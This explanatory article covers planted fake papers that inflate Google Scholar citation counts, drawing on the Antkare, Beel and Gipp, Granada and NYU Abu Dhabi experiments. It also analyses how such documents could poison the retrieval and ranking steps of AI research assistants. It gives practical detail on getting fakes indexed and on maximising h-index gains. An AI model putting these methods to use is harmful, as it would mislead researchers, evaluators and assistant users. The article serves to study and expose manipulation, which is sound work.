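# Fabricated documents on crawled web pages and the citation counts that AI research assistants use

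## How crawled pages become citation counts, and how AI tools use papers

A paper's citation count is the number of documents in an index that cite it. Researchers look at this count when deciding what to read, and hiring committees and funders often treat it as a quick stand-in for quality. Software gathers scholarly documents, extracts their references and adds up the citations to each paper, so the count depends on which documents the software includes.

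Some scholarly indexes include almost anything on the open web that looks like a paper. A person can exploit this with a planted document, a fake paper that cites real ones and is posted where a crawler (a program that follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds) will pick it up. In *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013), Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas reported that they had raised their own citation counts in 2012 with six planted documents.

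AI research assistants use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to find, rank or summarise scholarly papers. They usually take those papers, and sometimes their citation counts, from an index that somebody else maintains. A planted document might therefore distort an assistant's results as well as the index. Whether it can depends largely on how the index and the assistant process documents, starting with the crawler.

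### How a PDF becomes a citation

Google Scholar, the free search engine that Google launched in November 2004, is the best-known crawled index, meaning one that software builds automatically from web pages. According to Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, an individual author need only upload a PDF to a personal website and link to it from a publications page, and the crawler should normally find it "within several weeks". A second program, the parser, then takes the title, authors and date from the web page's machine-readable tags, if it has any. Otherwise it goes by layout, treating the largest text at the top of the first page as the title and the slightly smaller text next to it as the list of authors. Google recommends at least 24-point type for the title and 16 to 23 points for the names, which anyone can set in a word processor.

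Google also asks that a website consist mainly of scholarly articles, and its software presumably checks for this. *Google Scholar – Platforming the scholarly economy* points out that the method is a trade secret, so an outsider cannot list every filter that a planted document has to pass. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues described the index as including whatever authors upload, with no external control beforehand.

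The parser next looks for a heading such as "References" or "Bibliography" and reads the entries below it. When an entry matches a paper in the index, that paper gains one citation. No person enters or corrects the references, and Google warns that the software will misread some of them.

A document can add only one citation to a given paper. The help page for Google Scholar author profiles gives the example of an author who merges two versions of an article, with 27 and 4 citations, and ends up with 30 instead of 31, probably because one document cited both versions. Repeating a reference inside a planted document should therefore add nothing to the count. To add ten citations to one paper, a manipulator needs ten documents, preferably with different titles, since Google often treats documents with the same title as duplicates. Spreading citations across many papers takes far fewer documents,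 because a single document can list a hundred papers and add one citation to each. D documents that each list the same P papers add D × P citations.

Google updates citation counts automatically, without anyone's approval, to reflect what its crawler currently finds on the web. A planted document can drop out of the index after its author deletes it, but this may be slow because changes to papers already in the index usually take six to nine months to appear. While the citations last, they affect search rankings as well as reputation. Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* page calls the number of citations "an important part" of a work's rank in the results.

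### The h-index and the i10-index

Author profiles on Google Scholar show an author's total citations, h-index and i10-index, three measures that Google Scholar (2011) introduced together. The i10-index is the number of an author's papers with at least ten citations. The h-index is the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. Hirsch (2005) proposed the h-index in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, partly because a few "big hits" can inflate an author's total citation count.

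Google Scholar explains the h-index with five articles that have 17, 9, 6, 3 and 2 citations. Suppose one author wrote all five. At least three papers have three or more citations, but fewer than four have four or more, so the h-index is 3. Only one paper has at least ten citations, so the i10-index is 1. Now suppose someone posts planted documents that each cite all five papers.

| Planted documents | Citations of the five papers | Total | h-index | i10-index |
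|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17, 9, 6, 3, 2 | 37 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 18, 10, 7, 4, 3 | 42 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 21, 13, 10, 7, 6 | 57 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 25, 17, 14, 11, 10 | 77 | 5 | 5 |

The first document raises both indices, because the paper with nine citations and the paper with three were each one citation short of a threshold. After eight documents both indices have reached five, the number of papers the author has, and more fakes raise only the total citation count. The effect of the same batch of fakes therefore varies a good deal between authors, depending on how many papers each has and how many of those are just below a threshold.

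### Crawled and curated indexes

A curated index admits only selected sources. The oldest large one, Web of Science, goes back to Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index, which *OpenAlex* (Borrego and Urbano, 2025) dates to 1963 and which at first covered 613 journals. Its present owner, Clarivate, employs in-house editors with no ties to publishers or research institutes to choose the journals, according to *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria*. At its rival Scopus, which Elsevier launched in 2004, a board of scientists and researchers reviews every suggested title, according to *20 years of Scopus*. To add a citation to either index, a person must first get a text into a source that the selectors have admitted, so a PDF on a personal page does not count.

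Indexes that exercise this control find fewer citations. *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues, 2018) compared the three indexes on 2,448,055 citations to 2,299 highly cited English-language documents from 2006. Google Scholar found 94% of the citations, Scopus 60% and Web of Science 52%. In the humanities, Web of Science found only 27%. The sample came from Google's own list of classic papers, which may have favoured Google Scholar somewhat. But *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations’ COCI* (Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues, 2021), a larger comparison of six indexes, also found Google Scholar well ahead, with 88% of all citations against 60% for the runner-up.

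More than a third of the citations in the 2018 comparison appeared only in Google Scholar. Depending on the field, between 48% and 65% of these came from non-journal sources (theses, books, conference papers and unpublished work such as preprints), and between 19% and 38% came from documents in languages other than English. Most of these documents are presumably genuine scholarship not covered by a list of selected journals. They make planted documents harder to pick out, because the typical citing document found only by Google Scholar had no citations of its own, and neither does a newly planted one. Ignoring citations from uncited documents would therefore discard many real theses along with the fakes.

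OpenAlex, a free database with 271.3 million works in November 2025, falls between the two types. It matters here because software can query it freely, while Google Scholar offers no bulk access to its data. According to Borrego and Urbano, its records come chiefly from Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft built partly by crawling the web, and from Crossref, a registry to which publishers send details of their articles. Crossref does not clean what publishers send, so a false reference can pass into OpenAlex. OpenAlex also lacks many true references, because 64% of its records have no reference list and it drops any reference to a work it does not hold. The same planted document could therefore add a hundred citations in one index and none in another.

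### How an AI research assistant answers a question

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one such assistant stage by stage. It works from 45 million open-access papers, which its developers split into about 234 million 250-word passages. For each passage, the system stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning.

When a user types a question, the system turns the question into an embedding too and fetches the 100 passages whose numbers lie closest to it. This is retrieval. OpenScholar adds two further routes: a keyword search in Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, and a web search that it restricts to academic sites such as PubMed and the preprint server arXiv. (A preprint server hosts papers before or without peer review.)

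Together the routes can return as many as a thousand passages, more than the language model can use well. So in a step called re-ranking, a second model reads the question alongside each passage and scores the passage's relevance, and the system sorts the passages by score. Some assistants include other signals in the score, such as citation counts in OpenScholar, which also keeps at most three passages from any one paper. Only the top-ranked passages go to the language model, so anyone who can influence the order can influence the answer without changing the model.

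The model then writes a draft from those passages and attaches citations to its claims. It comments on its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises. Finally, it checks that the retrieved text supports every claim that needs a citation. This addresses the tendency of language models to make up citations, which Asai and colleagues found GPT-4o did for 78% to 90% of its citations without retrieval. But the process doesn't check whether the retrieved passages are true, so a sentence that accurately reports a planted document would pass.

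The effect of a planted document on an AI research tool depends on the tool's design. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that searches several indexes, adds candidates from the reference lists of the papers it finds, and then re-ranks them all by relevance without using citation counts. Raising a paper's citation count would not help it in this system. But if the first search returned a planted document, and the index held its reference list, the papers on that list would still become candidates.

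### Four steps and two aims

For planted citations to change what an assistant tells its user by way of citation counts, four things have to happen in order.

1. An index that the assistant relies on takes in the planted document. Entry into Google Scholar is not enough if the assistant searches OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar.
2. The index reads the document's references and adds them to the counts of the papers listed. As OpenAlex shows, an index can hold a document and still lack its references.
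3. The new counts change a ranking. The assistant has to use citation counts in the first place, and the increase has to be large enough to carry a paper past a competitor or a cut-off. Ten extra citations might do this for a paper that had three. They are unlikely to do it among papers with thousands.
4. The answer changes. The model may receive the promoted paper and ignore it, or the paper may only support what the answer would have said anyway.

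The purpose of these steps is to raise the standing of a real paper. The planted document matters only for its reference list. Its text can be nonsense as long as the parser accepts it, and the assistant's user never needs to see the document.

A manipulator may instead want an assistant to repeat the planted text as fact, such as an invented finding. The reference list then hardly matters, and the manipulation doesn't depend on counting citations. An index still has to include the document, and the assistant has to retrieve it, rank it high enough to use, and repeat its claims. Ranking by relevance helps this manipulator, who can word the text to match users' likely questions, but ranking by citations is an obstacle because a new document has none unless the manipulator plants more documents to cite it. An assistant that gives weight to citation counts is therefore more exposed to the promotion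 of real papers and probably somewhat less exposed to invented findings.

A case of planting is evidence only for the steps that somebody tested. The other steps remain inference, however plausible they look. Researchers who post fake papers and watch the citation counts on their Google Scholar profiles rise have tested indexing and counting in that one index, but not whether any AI tool would rank papers differently as a result. Researchers who post an invented claim and then ask a chatbot about it have tested whether the planted text gets into an answer, but they have not tested any effect on citation counts.

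## Early tests of Google Scholar with generated and altered papers

Computer scientists had put false documents into Google Scholar before it offered author profiles, as Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues acknowledged when reporting their own 2012 experiment. Cyril Labbé of the University of Grenoble made an invented scientist one of the most highly cited in the world. Jöran Beel and Bela Gipp of Otto von Guericke University in Magdeburg altered real papers and posted nonsensical ones. They also measured how closely the order of Google Scholar's results followed citation counts.

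### A hundred papers by Ike Antkare

Labbé called his scientist Ike Antkare, a pun on "I can't care", and explained the method in the ISSI Newsletter of June 2010. He generated the papers with SCIgen, a program an MIT research group had written to test how dubious conferences select papers. SCIgen uses a grammar, a set of hand-written rules for building sections and sentences from smaller parts, and fills the gaps with computer-science jargon. It produces nonsensical papers with a title, graphs and a bibliography.

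Labbé modified the program to list 100 titles, write a paper for each, and put all 100 titles in every bibliography, so that each paper cited itself and the other 99. If an index counts all these references, every paper has 100 citations and the author's h-index is 100 (or 99 if the index ignores a paper's reference to itself). Antkare's h-index had no upper limit, unlike that of a real author with a fixed list of papers, because each further fake would have added a paper to the list and a citation to each of the others.

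According to Labbé, Google Scholar would index a document only if it cited at least one paper already in the index, so papers that cited only one another would not qualify. He therefore generated one more document, supposedly Antkare's doctoral thesis at the "United Saints of Earth", which cited only real papers, and added it to the bibliographies of the other 100. Once the thesis was indexed because of its real references, the 100 papers qualified by citing it. Labbé did not report posting the 100 papers without the thesis, so the experiment doesn't establish that the thesis was needed.

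Labbé finally created web pages with links to all 101 PDFs, and he recommended submitting such pages to Google through its form rather than waiting for the crawler. From 8 April 2010, Scholarometer, an Indiana University tool that calculated author metrics from Google Scholar's data, showed Antkare with 102 publications and an h-index of 94, which put him 21st among the most highly cited scientists. Sigmund Freud was first with 183, and Albert Einstein was 36th with 84. An h-index of 94 requires at least 94 × 94 = 8,836 citations, so Google Scholar must have counted most of the 10,000 that the papers gave one another.

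Antkare kept this position for "a few months", according to Labbé's *Trends in Gaming Indicators* (2018). The experiment tested how Google Scholar indexed papers and counted citations, but not how it ordered search results. It was much larger than the Spanish researchers' later experiment. It added little to any real paper's citation count, because only the thesis cited real work. Labbé noted that he could just as easily have used real people's names, to promote or discredit them.

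Other people were already submitting SCIgen papers in earnest, and some of these papers were included in curated indexes. Labbé cites a 2009 conference, once indexed by both Web of Science and Scopus, where four of the 150 papers were generated with SCIgen. In *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, Cabanac and Labbé (2021) counted 243 such papers, of which publishers had retracted 12 and silently removed 34. Some had bibliographies edited to include genuine references, which Cabanac and Labbé took as evidence of citation manipulation.

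### Hidden text, added references and duplicates

Beel and Gipp ran their tests before Antkare's rise, between early and mid-2009 according to *Do you trust Google Scholar* (Beel, 2010). Most of the tests started from their own genuine papers. *Academic search engine spam and Google Scholar’s resilience against it* (Beel and Gipp, 2010) describes the work as a case study and proof of concept, and most of the results show whether Google Scholar indexed a given item.

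In one test, Beel and Gipp hid words in a paper before submitting it to a conference. They put some in white text on the first page, some in a layer behind the visible text, and some in tiny white lettering within a graphic. The conference accepted the paper, and its publisher, the engineering society IEEE, put it online without noticing the hidden words. About two months later, Google Scholar indexed the paper along with the hidden words, so a search for them could return a paper that did not visibly contain them. Google Scholar also indexed keywords hidden in altered copies of already published papers. It ignored only the keywords that Beel and Gipp typed into the PDF's metadata fields, which readers do not normally see either.

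In the test closest to citation planting, Beel and Gipp added references to the end of several published papers and uploaded the new versions. Google Scholar grouped each copy with its original and counted all the added references, even those to papers newer than the one citing them, which a simple comparison of dates would have caught. The added references raised the cited papers' citation counts and rankings. This method needs no invented author or new title, and a manipulator could alter a paper by a well-known researcher, who would then appear to have cited the manipulator's work.

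Google Scholar tended to list the newest PDF of a paper first, so a copy to which Beel and Gipp had added a Viagra advertisement replaced the original as the main download link.

Duplicate papers could add citations because Google Scholar apparently distinguished documents only by title. Beel and Gipp renamed their paper "Information retrieval on mind maps – what could it be good for?" as "Mind Maps and Information Retrieval", replaced some references and left the body unchanged. Google Scholar listed it as a new paper. It also misread the title of the PDF version of a book by Beel and treated it as a separate work from the printed version, so every paper in the book's bibliography received two citations instead of one. A manipulator may therefore be able to produce ten citing documents by writing one and giving it ten titles.

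### Documents that Google Scholar left out

Beel and Gipp generated six papers with SCIgen, put one real reference among the invented ones, and posted the papers on a made-up researcher's homepage on their university's website. Google's general web search indexed the homepage and the PDFs after three weeks, but Google Scholar did not. They then uploaded one of the six to Academia.edu, a social network for researchers. Two months later, Google Scholar had indexed that paper from both Academia.edu and the university website, and the real paper it cited had moved up in the rankings.

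Beel and Gipp inferred that Google Scholar accepted unknown papers only from websites it trusted, but accepted further copies of known papers from any site. That would explain why it had readily indexed altered versions of known papers from Beel's private website. The inference rests on very few documents, though, and other results complicate it. Google Scholar never indexed the PDFs they uploaded to Mendeley and ResearchGate, two other sites for researchers, although it held other people's PDFs from both. Its initial rejection of the six papers also suggests that citing an indexed paper, which Labbé described as a requirement, was not enough on its own.

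Beel and Gipp also generated fourteen more papers, replaced the nonsense bibliographies with real references, and published the papers as a book with Grin, one of several print-on-demand publishers that would issue a book with an ISBN for free within minutes. Google Books indexed the book after a few weeks, and Google Scholar some weeks after that. All fourteen papers appeared as separate entries, and around a hundred real papers gained citations. If Google Scholar did filter by source, it checked the website or publisher and evidently not the text, which was gibberish.

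### Citation counts and the order of results

Google had disclosed that Google Scholar's ranking weighed a paper's full text, author, place of publication and citations, but not how much each mattered. In *Google Scholar’s Ranking Algorithm*, Beel and Gipp (2009) tried to infer this from search results. In October 2008 their program ran ten full-text searches and ten title searches and recorded the position and citation count of each result, up to Google Scholar's limit of 1,000 per search. It collected 19,612 results.

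Papers with more citations tended to rank higher in every search. The results for "Dell" followed citation counts so closely that citations looked like practically the only factor. The relationship was weaker for "Childhood", and the graph for "Progress" looked as if Google Scholar had sorted two lists by citations and then merged them. Beel and Gipp concluded that Google Scholar weighted citation counts most heavily.

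Beel and Gipp checked other factors on smaller samples. Over ten searches, 86% of the first ten results had the search term in the title, against 26% of the last ten. How often the term occurred in the full text seemed to make no difference. The top results were not older on average, although older papers have had more time to collect citations, and Beel and Gipp suspected that Google Scholar boosted recent papers to compensate. Author names also affected the ranking. The first result for "white LED" was a history of the Federalists by Leonard D. White, whom the index listed as "LED White".

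The search results alone are weaker evidence that citation counts affect ranking than the conclusion suggests. Highly cited papers may rank high partly for other reasons that Beel and Gipp could not measure, such as the journal's reputation. A high ranking can also increase a paper's citations by bringing it more readers. In most of their graphs, Beel and Gipp replaced the citation counts with ranks (1 for the lowest count in a search, 2 for the next lowest, and so on). These graphs therefore show whether more citations went with a better position, but not how many more citations a paper would have needed to move up. Beel and Gipp wrote that the strength of the effect "remains unclear" and announced more exhaustive studies.

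The spam tests partly make up for this, because Beel and Gipp raised the citation counts themselves and then saw the rankings improve, as a test of cause and effect requires. But they did not publish the rankings before and after, the number of citations each paper gained, or the changes in rank of similar papers they had left alone. Together, the studies make it likely that planted citations could raise a paper's ranking in Google Scholar in 2009, but they give no basis for estimating by how much.

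Google has changed its ranking algorithm since then, so the 2008 measurements cannot be applied to the current service, and even less to AI research assistants, which have their own ranking methods. The broad finding has held up better. SMU Libraries, at Singapore Management University, summarised numerous later studies as showing that Google Scholar gives heavy weight to citation counts and title matches.

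### Why academic search had weaker spam controls

Google already knew how to fight most of these tricks. Web spammers had long used hidden text, duplicate pages and "link farms", networks of dummy websites that link to a page to raise its ranking. Planted documents raise a paper's citation count in the same way. Researchers had published many methods for detecting web spam, and search engines used them with some success. Yet in *On the Robustness of Google Scholar against Spam*, a conference poster from June 2010, Beel and Gipp judged Google Scholar "far easier to spam" than Google's web search, with rudimentary protection or none. The homepage test is a partial exception, since web search indexed the fakes first. However, web search indexes almost any page and relies on ranking to keep bad ones low in the results, while a citation counts as soon as the citing document enters Google Scholar.

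Google did not explain the difference, which probably arose because academic spam seemed a minor threat. Beel and Gipp had heard several arguments for that view. A web spammer can set up pages automatically within seconds, whereas altering PDFs or publishing a book takes time. The web spammer also earns money from each visitor, while a researcher can hardly put a monetary value on an extra citation. Most importantly, researchers are not anonymous. A search engine can permanently ban a cheat's papers, and the cheat's reputation may never recover, whereas a banned web spammer can register another domain.

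Beel and Gipp thought this too optimistic, because some researchers cheat despite the risks. They argued that a little-known journal could gain a lot from higher citation counts, then start again under a new name if it was caught. They had withdrawn their own papers from two journals that asked them, after acceptance, to add references to the journals' earlier articles. They also thought ordinary advertisers might do the same once they learned how easy manipulation was.

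The argument from reputation is also weak because fake papers can have invented authors. In the experiments, neither Antkare nor the researcher whose homepage offered the six SCIgen papers existed. When an invented author cites a real one, the real author may be the culprit, an innocent beneficiary, or the target of a rival who hopes to get them banned. Beel and Gipp raised this last possibility and compared it to companies clicking on a competitor's advertisements to use up its budget. An index that punishes whoever gains from fake citations would help that rival.

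They proposed that academic search engines ignore hidden text, test whether a document makes sense, and count only the references in the publisher's version of a paper where one exists. The last rule would have excluded the references they added to published papers, but not those in the fourteen nonsense papers in the Grin book, because those references were in the publisher's version.

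## Six invented papers on a University of Granada website

Google opened its author profiles to everyone in November 2011 and added a ranking of journals, Google Scholar Metrics, in April 2012. Emilio Delgado López-Cózar and Nicolás Robinson-García of the University of Granada and Daniel Torres-Salinas of the University of Navarra wanted to know how easily researchers could raise their own figures in both. All three belonged to EC3, a research group that studies how to evaluate science. Ike Antkare's papers had mostly cited one another, but the new fakes would cite EC3's real publications, so real researchers could benefit from the citations.

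They chose the crudest method they could think of. It needed no paper-generating program, only some copied text, Google Translate and a web page.

### The pilot document

At the end of January 2012, Robinson-García posted a document under his own name that cited 36 publications by Torres-Salinas. On 18 February, Google Scholar notified Torres-Salinas by email that Robinson-García had cited his work.

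*Suplementary Material to Manuscript*, by Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, contains the document's text. The text describes, in very poor English, the 125 articles that EC3 had published since 1986. Google Translate had turned some of the group's surnames into ordinary words, so that Moneda Corrochano became "Corrochano currency" and Ruiz Baños became "Bathrooms Ruiz". Stray formatting codes surround some of the figure and table numbers.

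### Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador

For the main test, the three researchers divided the same text into six documents and invented an author, Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador, named after the cyclists Marco Pantani and Alberto Contador, who were both accused of doping. Each document cited the same 129 publications by members of EC3, so they expected 6 × 129 = 774 new citations. The work took less than half a day, according to the working paper that first reported the test, *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2012).

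The first of the six, "The EC3 Research Group Papers", consists of an abstract, a two-paragraph introduction and the reference list. The introduction cites none of the 129 references and lists four further sections that do not exist. The Spanish version of the working paper, *Manipular Google Scholar Citations y Google Scholar Metrics*, adds that the researchers explicitly presented the documents as working papers and did not mean anyone to take them for scientific publications.

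On 17 April 2012 they put the documents on a simple web page within the university's domain, ugr.es. They avoided repositories, where universities store their researchers' papers, because they did not want to test the repositories' checks as well. Google Scholar indexed the documents on 12 May, 25 days later.

Beel and Gipp had less success in 2009, when Google Scholar did not index six SCIgen papers on their own university's website until they uploaded one elsewhere. The Granada documents contained more or less meaningful text and 129 real references each, compared with one in each SCIgen paper, and Google may have changed its rules in the intervening three years. Neither team tested these differences separately, so the reason for the different outcome remains unknown.

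A later press release, Basque Research's *Science se hace eco de un experimento español* (2013), called the text senseless and took its indexing as proof that Google ignores content altogether. That conclusion is too strong, because the text, though clumsy, describes the group whose papers it cites and might well have passed an automatic filter against gibberish. Beel and Gipp's book of fourteen SCIgen papers is better evidence that Google Scholar had no such filter.

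The experiment shows that Google Scholar treated six documents by one author, with identical reference lists, as six separate sources of citations. A later measure, the c²-index, is meant to detect this kind of pattern, in which a few documents each cite the same author many times.

### Changes in the authors' profiles

Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues published their own Google Scholar profile figures from before and after the test. The second column below shows their count of each author's papers that Pantani-Contador cited.

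| Author | Papers cited | Citations | h-index | i10-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson-García | 4 | 4 → 29 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
| Torres-Salinas | 32 | 227 → 416 | 9 → 11 | 7 → 17 |
| Delgado López-Cózar | 72 | 862 → 1,297 | 15 → 17 | 20 → 40 |

(The working paper's table gives Torres-Salinas 409 citations after the test, but its own screenshot of his profile shows 416.)

With six new citations per paper, the three authors should have gained 24, 192 and 432 citations. They gained 25, 189 and 435. Google Scholar must therefore have read and matched almost every reference. A few genuine citations or missed references could account for the differences. The researchers did not say when they recorded the "before" figures, which may already include citations from the pilot.

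Robinson-García's total rose more than sevenfold because he started with four citations. Delgado López-Cózar gained 17 times as many citations, but his total rose by half.

The i10-index counts papers with at least ten citations, so six more citations per paper raised a researcher's index by one for each paper that already had between four and nine. Torres-Salinas must have had about ten such papers and Delgado López-Cózar about twenty. None of Robinson-García's papers had as many as four citations, so his i10-index stayed at zero.

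His h-index rose from 1 to 4 because each of the four cited papers now had at least six citations. The h-indices of his senior colleagues rose less, since the threshold rises with the index and extra citations to papers already well above it have no effect. Torres-Salinas evidently had fewer than about 12 papers that already had six citations, so he did not reach an h-index of 12, which requires 12 papers with at least 12 citations each.

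Six planted documents cannot raise any author's h-index by more than six, however many of the author's papers they cite. If an author has an h-index of 16 with the fakes counted, sixteen papers have at least 16 citations each. Without the fakes, each of those papers loses at most six citations and still has at least ten, so the author's h-index was already at least 10. The same argument works for any number of documents.

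Google Scholar also calculates both indices from recent citations alone, which at the time meant those received since 2007. By that count, Delgado López-Cózar's h-index rose from 10 to 15 and his i10-index from 11 to 33. The fake papers had a larger effect on these figures, probably because many of his older papers had slightly too few recent citations to count toward the indices.

Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues concluded that the h-index is fairly stable for experienced researchers and volatile for beginners, and that the opposite is true of the i10-index. But the i10-index's stability for beginners depends on the number of fakes. Four more documents would have given each of Robinson-García's four papers at least ten citations, raising his i10-index from 0 to 4. The apparent stability of the h-index is also limited protection, because, as the team pointed out, a manipulator could raise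 it with far fewer citations by citing only the papers just below the threshold than by citing everything.

### Calculated effects on journals

The experiment did not change any journal's rank. Google Scholar Metrics ranked journals by the h-index of their articles from the previous five years. It did not update automatically, and its figures dated from 1 April, before Pantani-Contador existed. The researchers instead calculated what would have happened to the two journals in which EC3 had published most.

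They calculated that the h-index of *El Profesional de la Información* would have risen from 12 to 19, moving it from 20th to 5th place among Spanish-language journals. The h-index of *Revista Española de Documentación Científica* would have risen only from 9 to 10, but so many journals were tied that this would have moved it from 74th to 54th.

The figure of 19 cannot be right. Six extra citations per article can raise a journal's h-index by at most six, in this case from 12 to 18. The researchers seem to have taken the old index of 12 and added the seven articles that would have passed 12 citations. But an h-index of 19 requires 19 articles with at least 19 citations each, and those seven would have had at most 18. The jump to 5th place is therefore doubtful too. The smaller rise calculated for the other journal is possible, and it illustrates how much one or two citations can matter in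 a ranking where many journals have similar low scores.

Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues also listed 47 researchers and 51 journals that benefited, among them *Nature*, *The Lancet* and the journal that later published their own article. For everyone but the three experimenters, the listed gain is exactly six times the number of papers cited. The team evidently calculated these gains by multiplication, but the close match in the three observed profiles makes them plausible.

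### Google's response

Google Scholar alerted the members of EC3 to the new citations, and several colleagues asked the experimenters who Pantani-Contador was. Such alerts can still expose fakes. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes an alert that led to preprints by non-existent authors. A researcher whose work the preprints cited denied any part in them and said he had asked for their retraction.

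On 17 May, five days after Google Scholar had indexed the documents, the experimenters deleted them and the web page to see whether it would drop the citations. It had not done so by 29 May. Google Scholar usually takes months to update existing entries, so twelve days was a short wait, and a reader of the blog The Scholarly Kitchen later called the test unfair to Google.

On 29 May the researchers described the experiment in the university's repository and on their group's blog. Two days later, Google removed Pantani-Contador's documents and hid the three authors' profiles. It restored the profiles, without the false citations, after "some weeks", according to the journal article, or "a few days", according to a comment by Robinson-García on The Scholarly Kitchen. Google never contacted the authors.

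The working paper had not mentioned the pilot document, and Google left it in place. Its citations still counted after the profiles returned, even though the PDF was no longer online. According to Robinson-García, the citations disappeared in mid-August, about six months after the first alert.

Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues inferred that Google had reacted to their disclosure rather than detected the deception. The timing supports this inference, and so does the survival of the pilot, which used much the same text and cited many of the same papers. The comparison is imperfect because the pilot had a real author and a single reference list, which made it look less suspicious. The pilot's eventual removal doesn't show that anyone at Google found it, since a routine update may have dropped it from Google Scholar because the PDF was no longer online.

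Google's later conduct has been similar. In 2024 the press reported on Larry, a cat with an inflated citation record on Google Scholar, and Google removed his citations within a week. Richardson (2025) reports in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that a year later Google had not removed purchased citations from fake papers, which the investigators in Larry's case had publicly exposed. Publicity may prompt Google to remove the case in the news, but it has not reliably led Google to remove similar ones.

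### Whether Google Scholar is worse than its rivals

The working paper attracted wide attention only in December 2012, after its authors posted it on arXiv. Some readers were unimpressed, including the librarian Gary Price, who wrote that people manipulate open-web search engines all the time and that the results were no surprise (Price (2012), in *New Working Paper*).

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, took the experiment more seriously on The Scholarly Kitchen. He contrasted Google with Thomson Reuters, which then owned Web of Science and suspended dozens of journals each year for inflating their citation figures through self-citation. In 2012 it also suspended several for citing one another in what Davis called a "citation cartel". Thomson Reuters sold its citation data, so it had a commercial reason to keep them clean. Davis saw no reason for Google, which sold advertising, to pay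 people to police a free index.

Several readers replied that people game Web of Science too. One, who worked with the editors of 33 journals, said that the editors regularly saw rival journals press authors for citations, and that a subscription to the Thomson Reuters data would cost $30,000. Another preferred free data that somebody might manipulate over secure data that he could not afford. A third complained that Thomson Reuters made its corrections in private. A commenter speaking for the company answered that subscribers could look up the citation patterns that led to each suspension.

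Robinson-García accepted that nobody can stop manipulation entirely and that both indexes contain errors. But he replied that Google Scholar was much easier to manipulate and that "free does not equal transparent". Google Scholar Metrics, for instance, listed only the articles that contributed to a journal's h-index. Authors could not separate citations in journal articles from those in other documents, although Google's software could already recognise many journal articles. He thought a filter for this would take little effort to offer and would let readers judge the citations for themselves.

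The reply argues persuasively that Google Scholar is easier to manipulate than Web of Science. Manipulating Web of Science usually takes the help of authors or editors who have something to lose, while the Granada group needed only an afternoon and a university web page. The evidence on transparency is more mixed. Anyone could see which documents cited a paper on Google Scholar without a subscription, and in May the researchers had praised this visibility because it helped colleagues spot Pantani-Contador. After Google silently removed him, they called its lack of transparency the main obstacle to using Google Scholar for research evaluation.

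They also wanted Google to show how many of an author's citations were self-citations. They acknowledged that this would not have exposed their own scheme, because the citing author was invented.

A commenter on the blog also called the experiment itself "pure scientific fraud", doubted that real researchers would risk their careers in this way, and asked why anyone would publish instructions. Robinson-García denied that it was fraud, saying that the group had not submitted anything to a journal and that the documents could just as well have been class reading lists that Google mistook for research. The comparison is weak, since reading lists do not normally have abstracts and fictitious authors. But the researchers disclosed the deception within six weeks and deleted the files even earlier, which someone seeking a lasting advantage would be unlikely to do.

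Later evidence weakens the commenter's doubt about real researchers. In April 2025 a seller on WhatsApp offered 100 Google Scholar citations for $300, and Richardson traced many of the citations on an apparent client's profile to two fake journals. The incentive was already visible in December 2013, when Jonathan Eisen, of the University of California, Davis, told a reporter for *Science* that Google Scholar's broad coverage allowed people to game it seriously. He also said that he put his own Google Scholar figures on his CV (Eisen, in *Some additional details of my discussion w/ reporter John Bohannon*).

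### Six citations per paper

The Granada experiment tested only indexing and counting. The researchers did not compare search results before and after, so they could not tell whether the cited papers rose in the rankings. The experiment also predated language-model research assistants.

The large totals in the profiles are also a poor guide to how the citations would affect such a tool. Delgado López-Cózar gained 435 citations, but they were spread over 72 papers, so a ranking that uses each paper's own citation count would have included an average of about six more per paper.

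## A fictional author with 380 citations, and 50 more bought

The Granada researchers pasted their six documents together by hand. About a decade later, ChatGPT could write such documents, and companies were selling citations over WhatsApp. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, four computer scientists at New York University Abu Dhabi, tried both methods. They invented a scientist at a fictional university, gave the scientist 380 citations using papers written by ChatGPT, and then bought 50 more for $300. The preprint also proposes the c²-index, a measure for spotting manipulated profiles. *Scientific Reports* published a later version of the study in 2025.

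### Twenty papers by ChatGPT

The team asked ChatGPT for abstracts about fake news and then for matching introductions. The 20 resulting papers cited only one another, so that no real scientist would gain from them.

The fake papers then needed websites to host them. Only arXiv kept them out, because it requires new users to have an email address at a credible research institution or an endorsement from another user. OSF and Authorea opened accounts without any check, looked over the papers and accepted them after two days. ResearchGate asked for proof of research activity but apparently did not verify it, and it accepted the papers immediately.

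Google Scholar then credited the fictional scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Among authors who listed "Fake News" as a research area, the scientist ranked 36th by citations.

These are exactly the figures we would expect if each of the 20 papers cites the other 19. That gives 20 × 19 = 380 citations, or 19 per paper. The h-index would then be 19, because an h-index of 20 requires 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

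But some of the 20 papers also cited nonexistent papers attributed to the fictional scientist. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Google Scholar created entries for these papers too and included their citations in the total. If it had also counted 380 citations among the 20 real files, the total would have been higher than 380. Perhaps Google Scholar missed a few references, or some of the 20 papers did not cite all the others. The preprint does not give the paper-by-paper counts needed to explain the discrepancy.

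The h-index limits how many citations the phantom papers can have contributed. An h-index of 19 requires 19 papers with at least 19 citations each, or 361 in total. Unless nearly all the papers cited the same phantom, those 19 papers were among the 20 that existed. That leaves at most 19 of the 380 citations, or 5%, for the twentieth paper and all the phantoms together.

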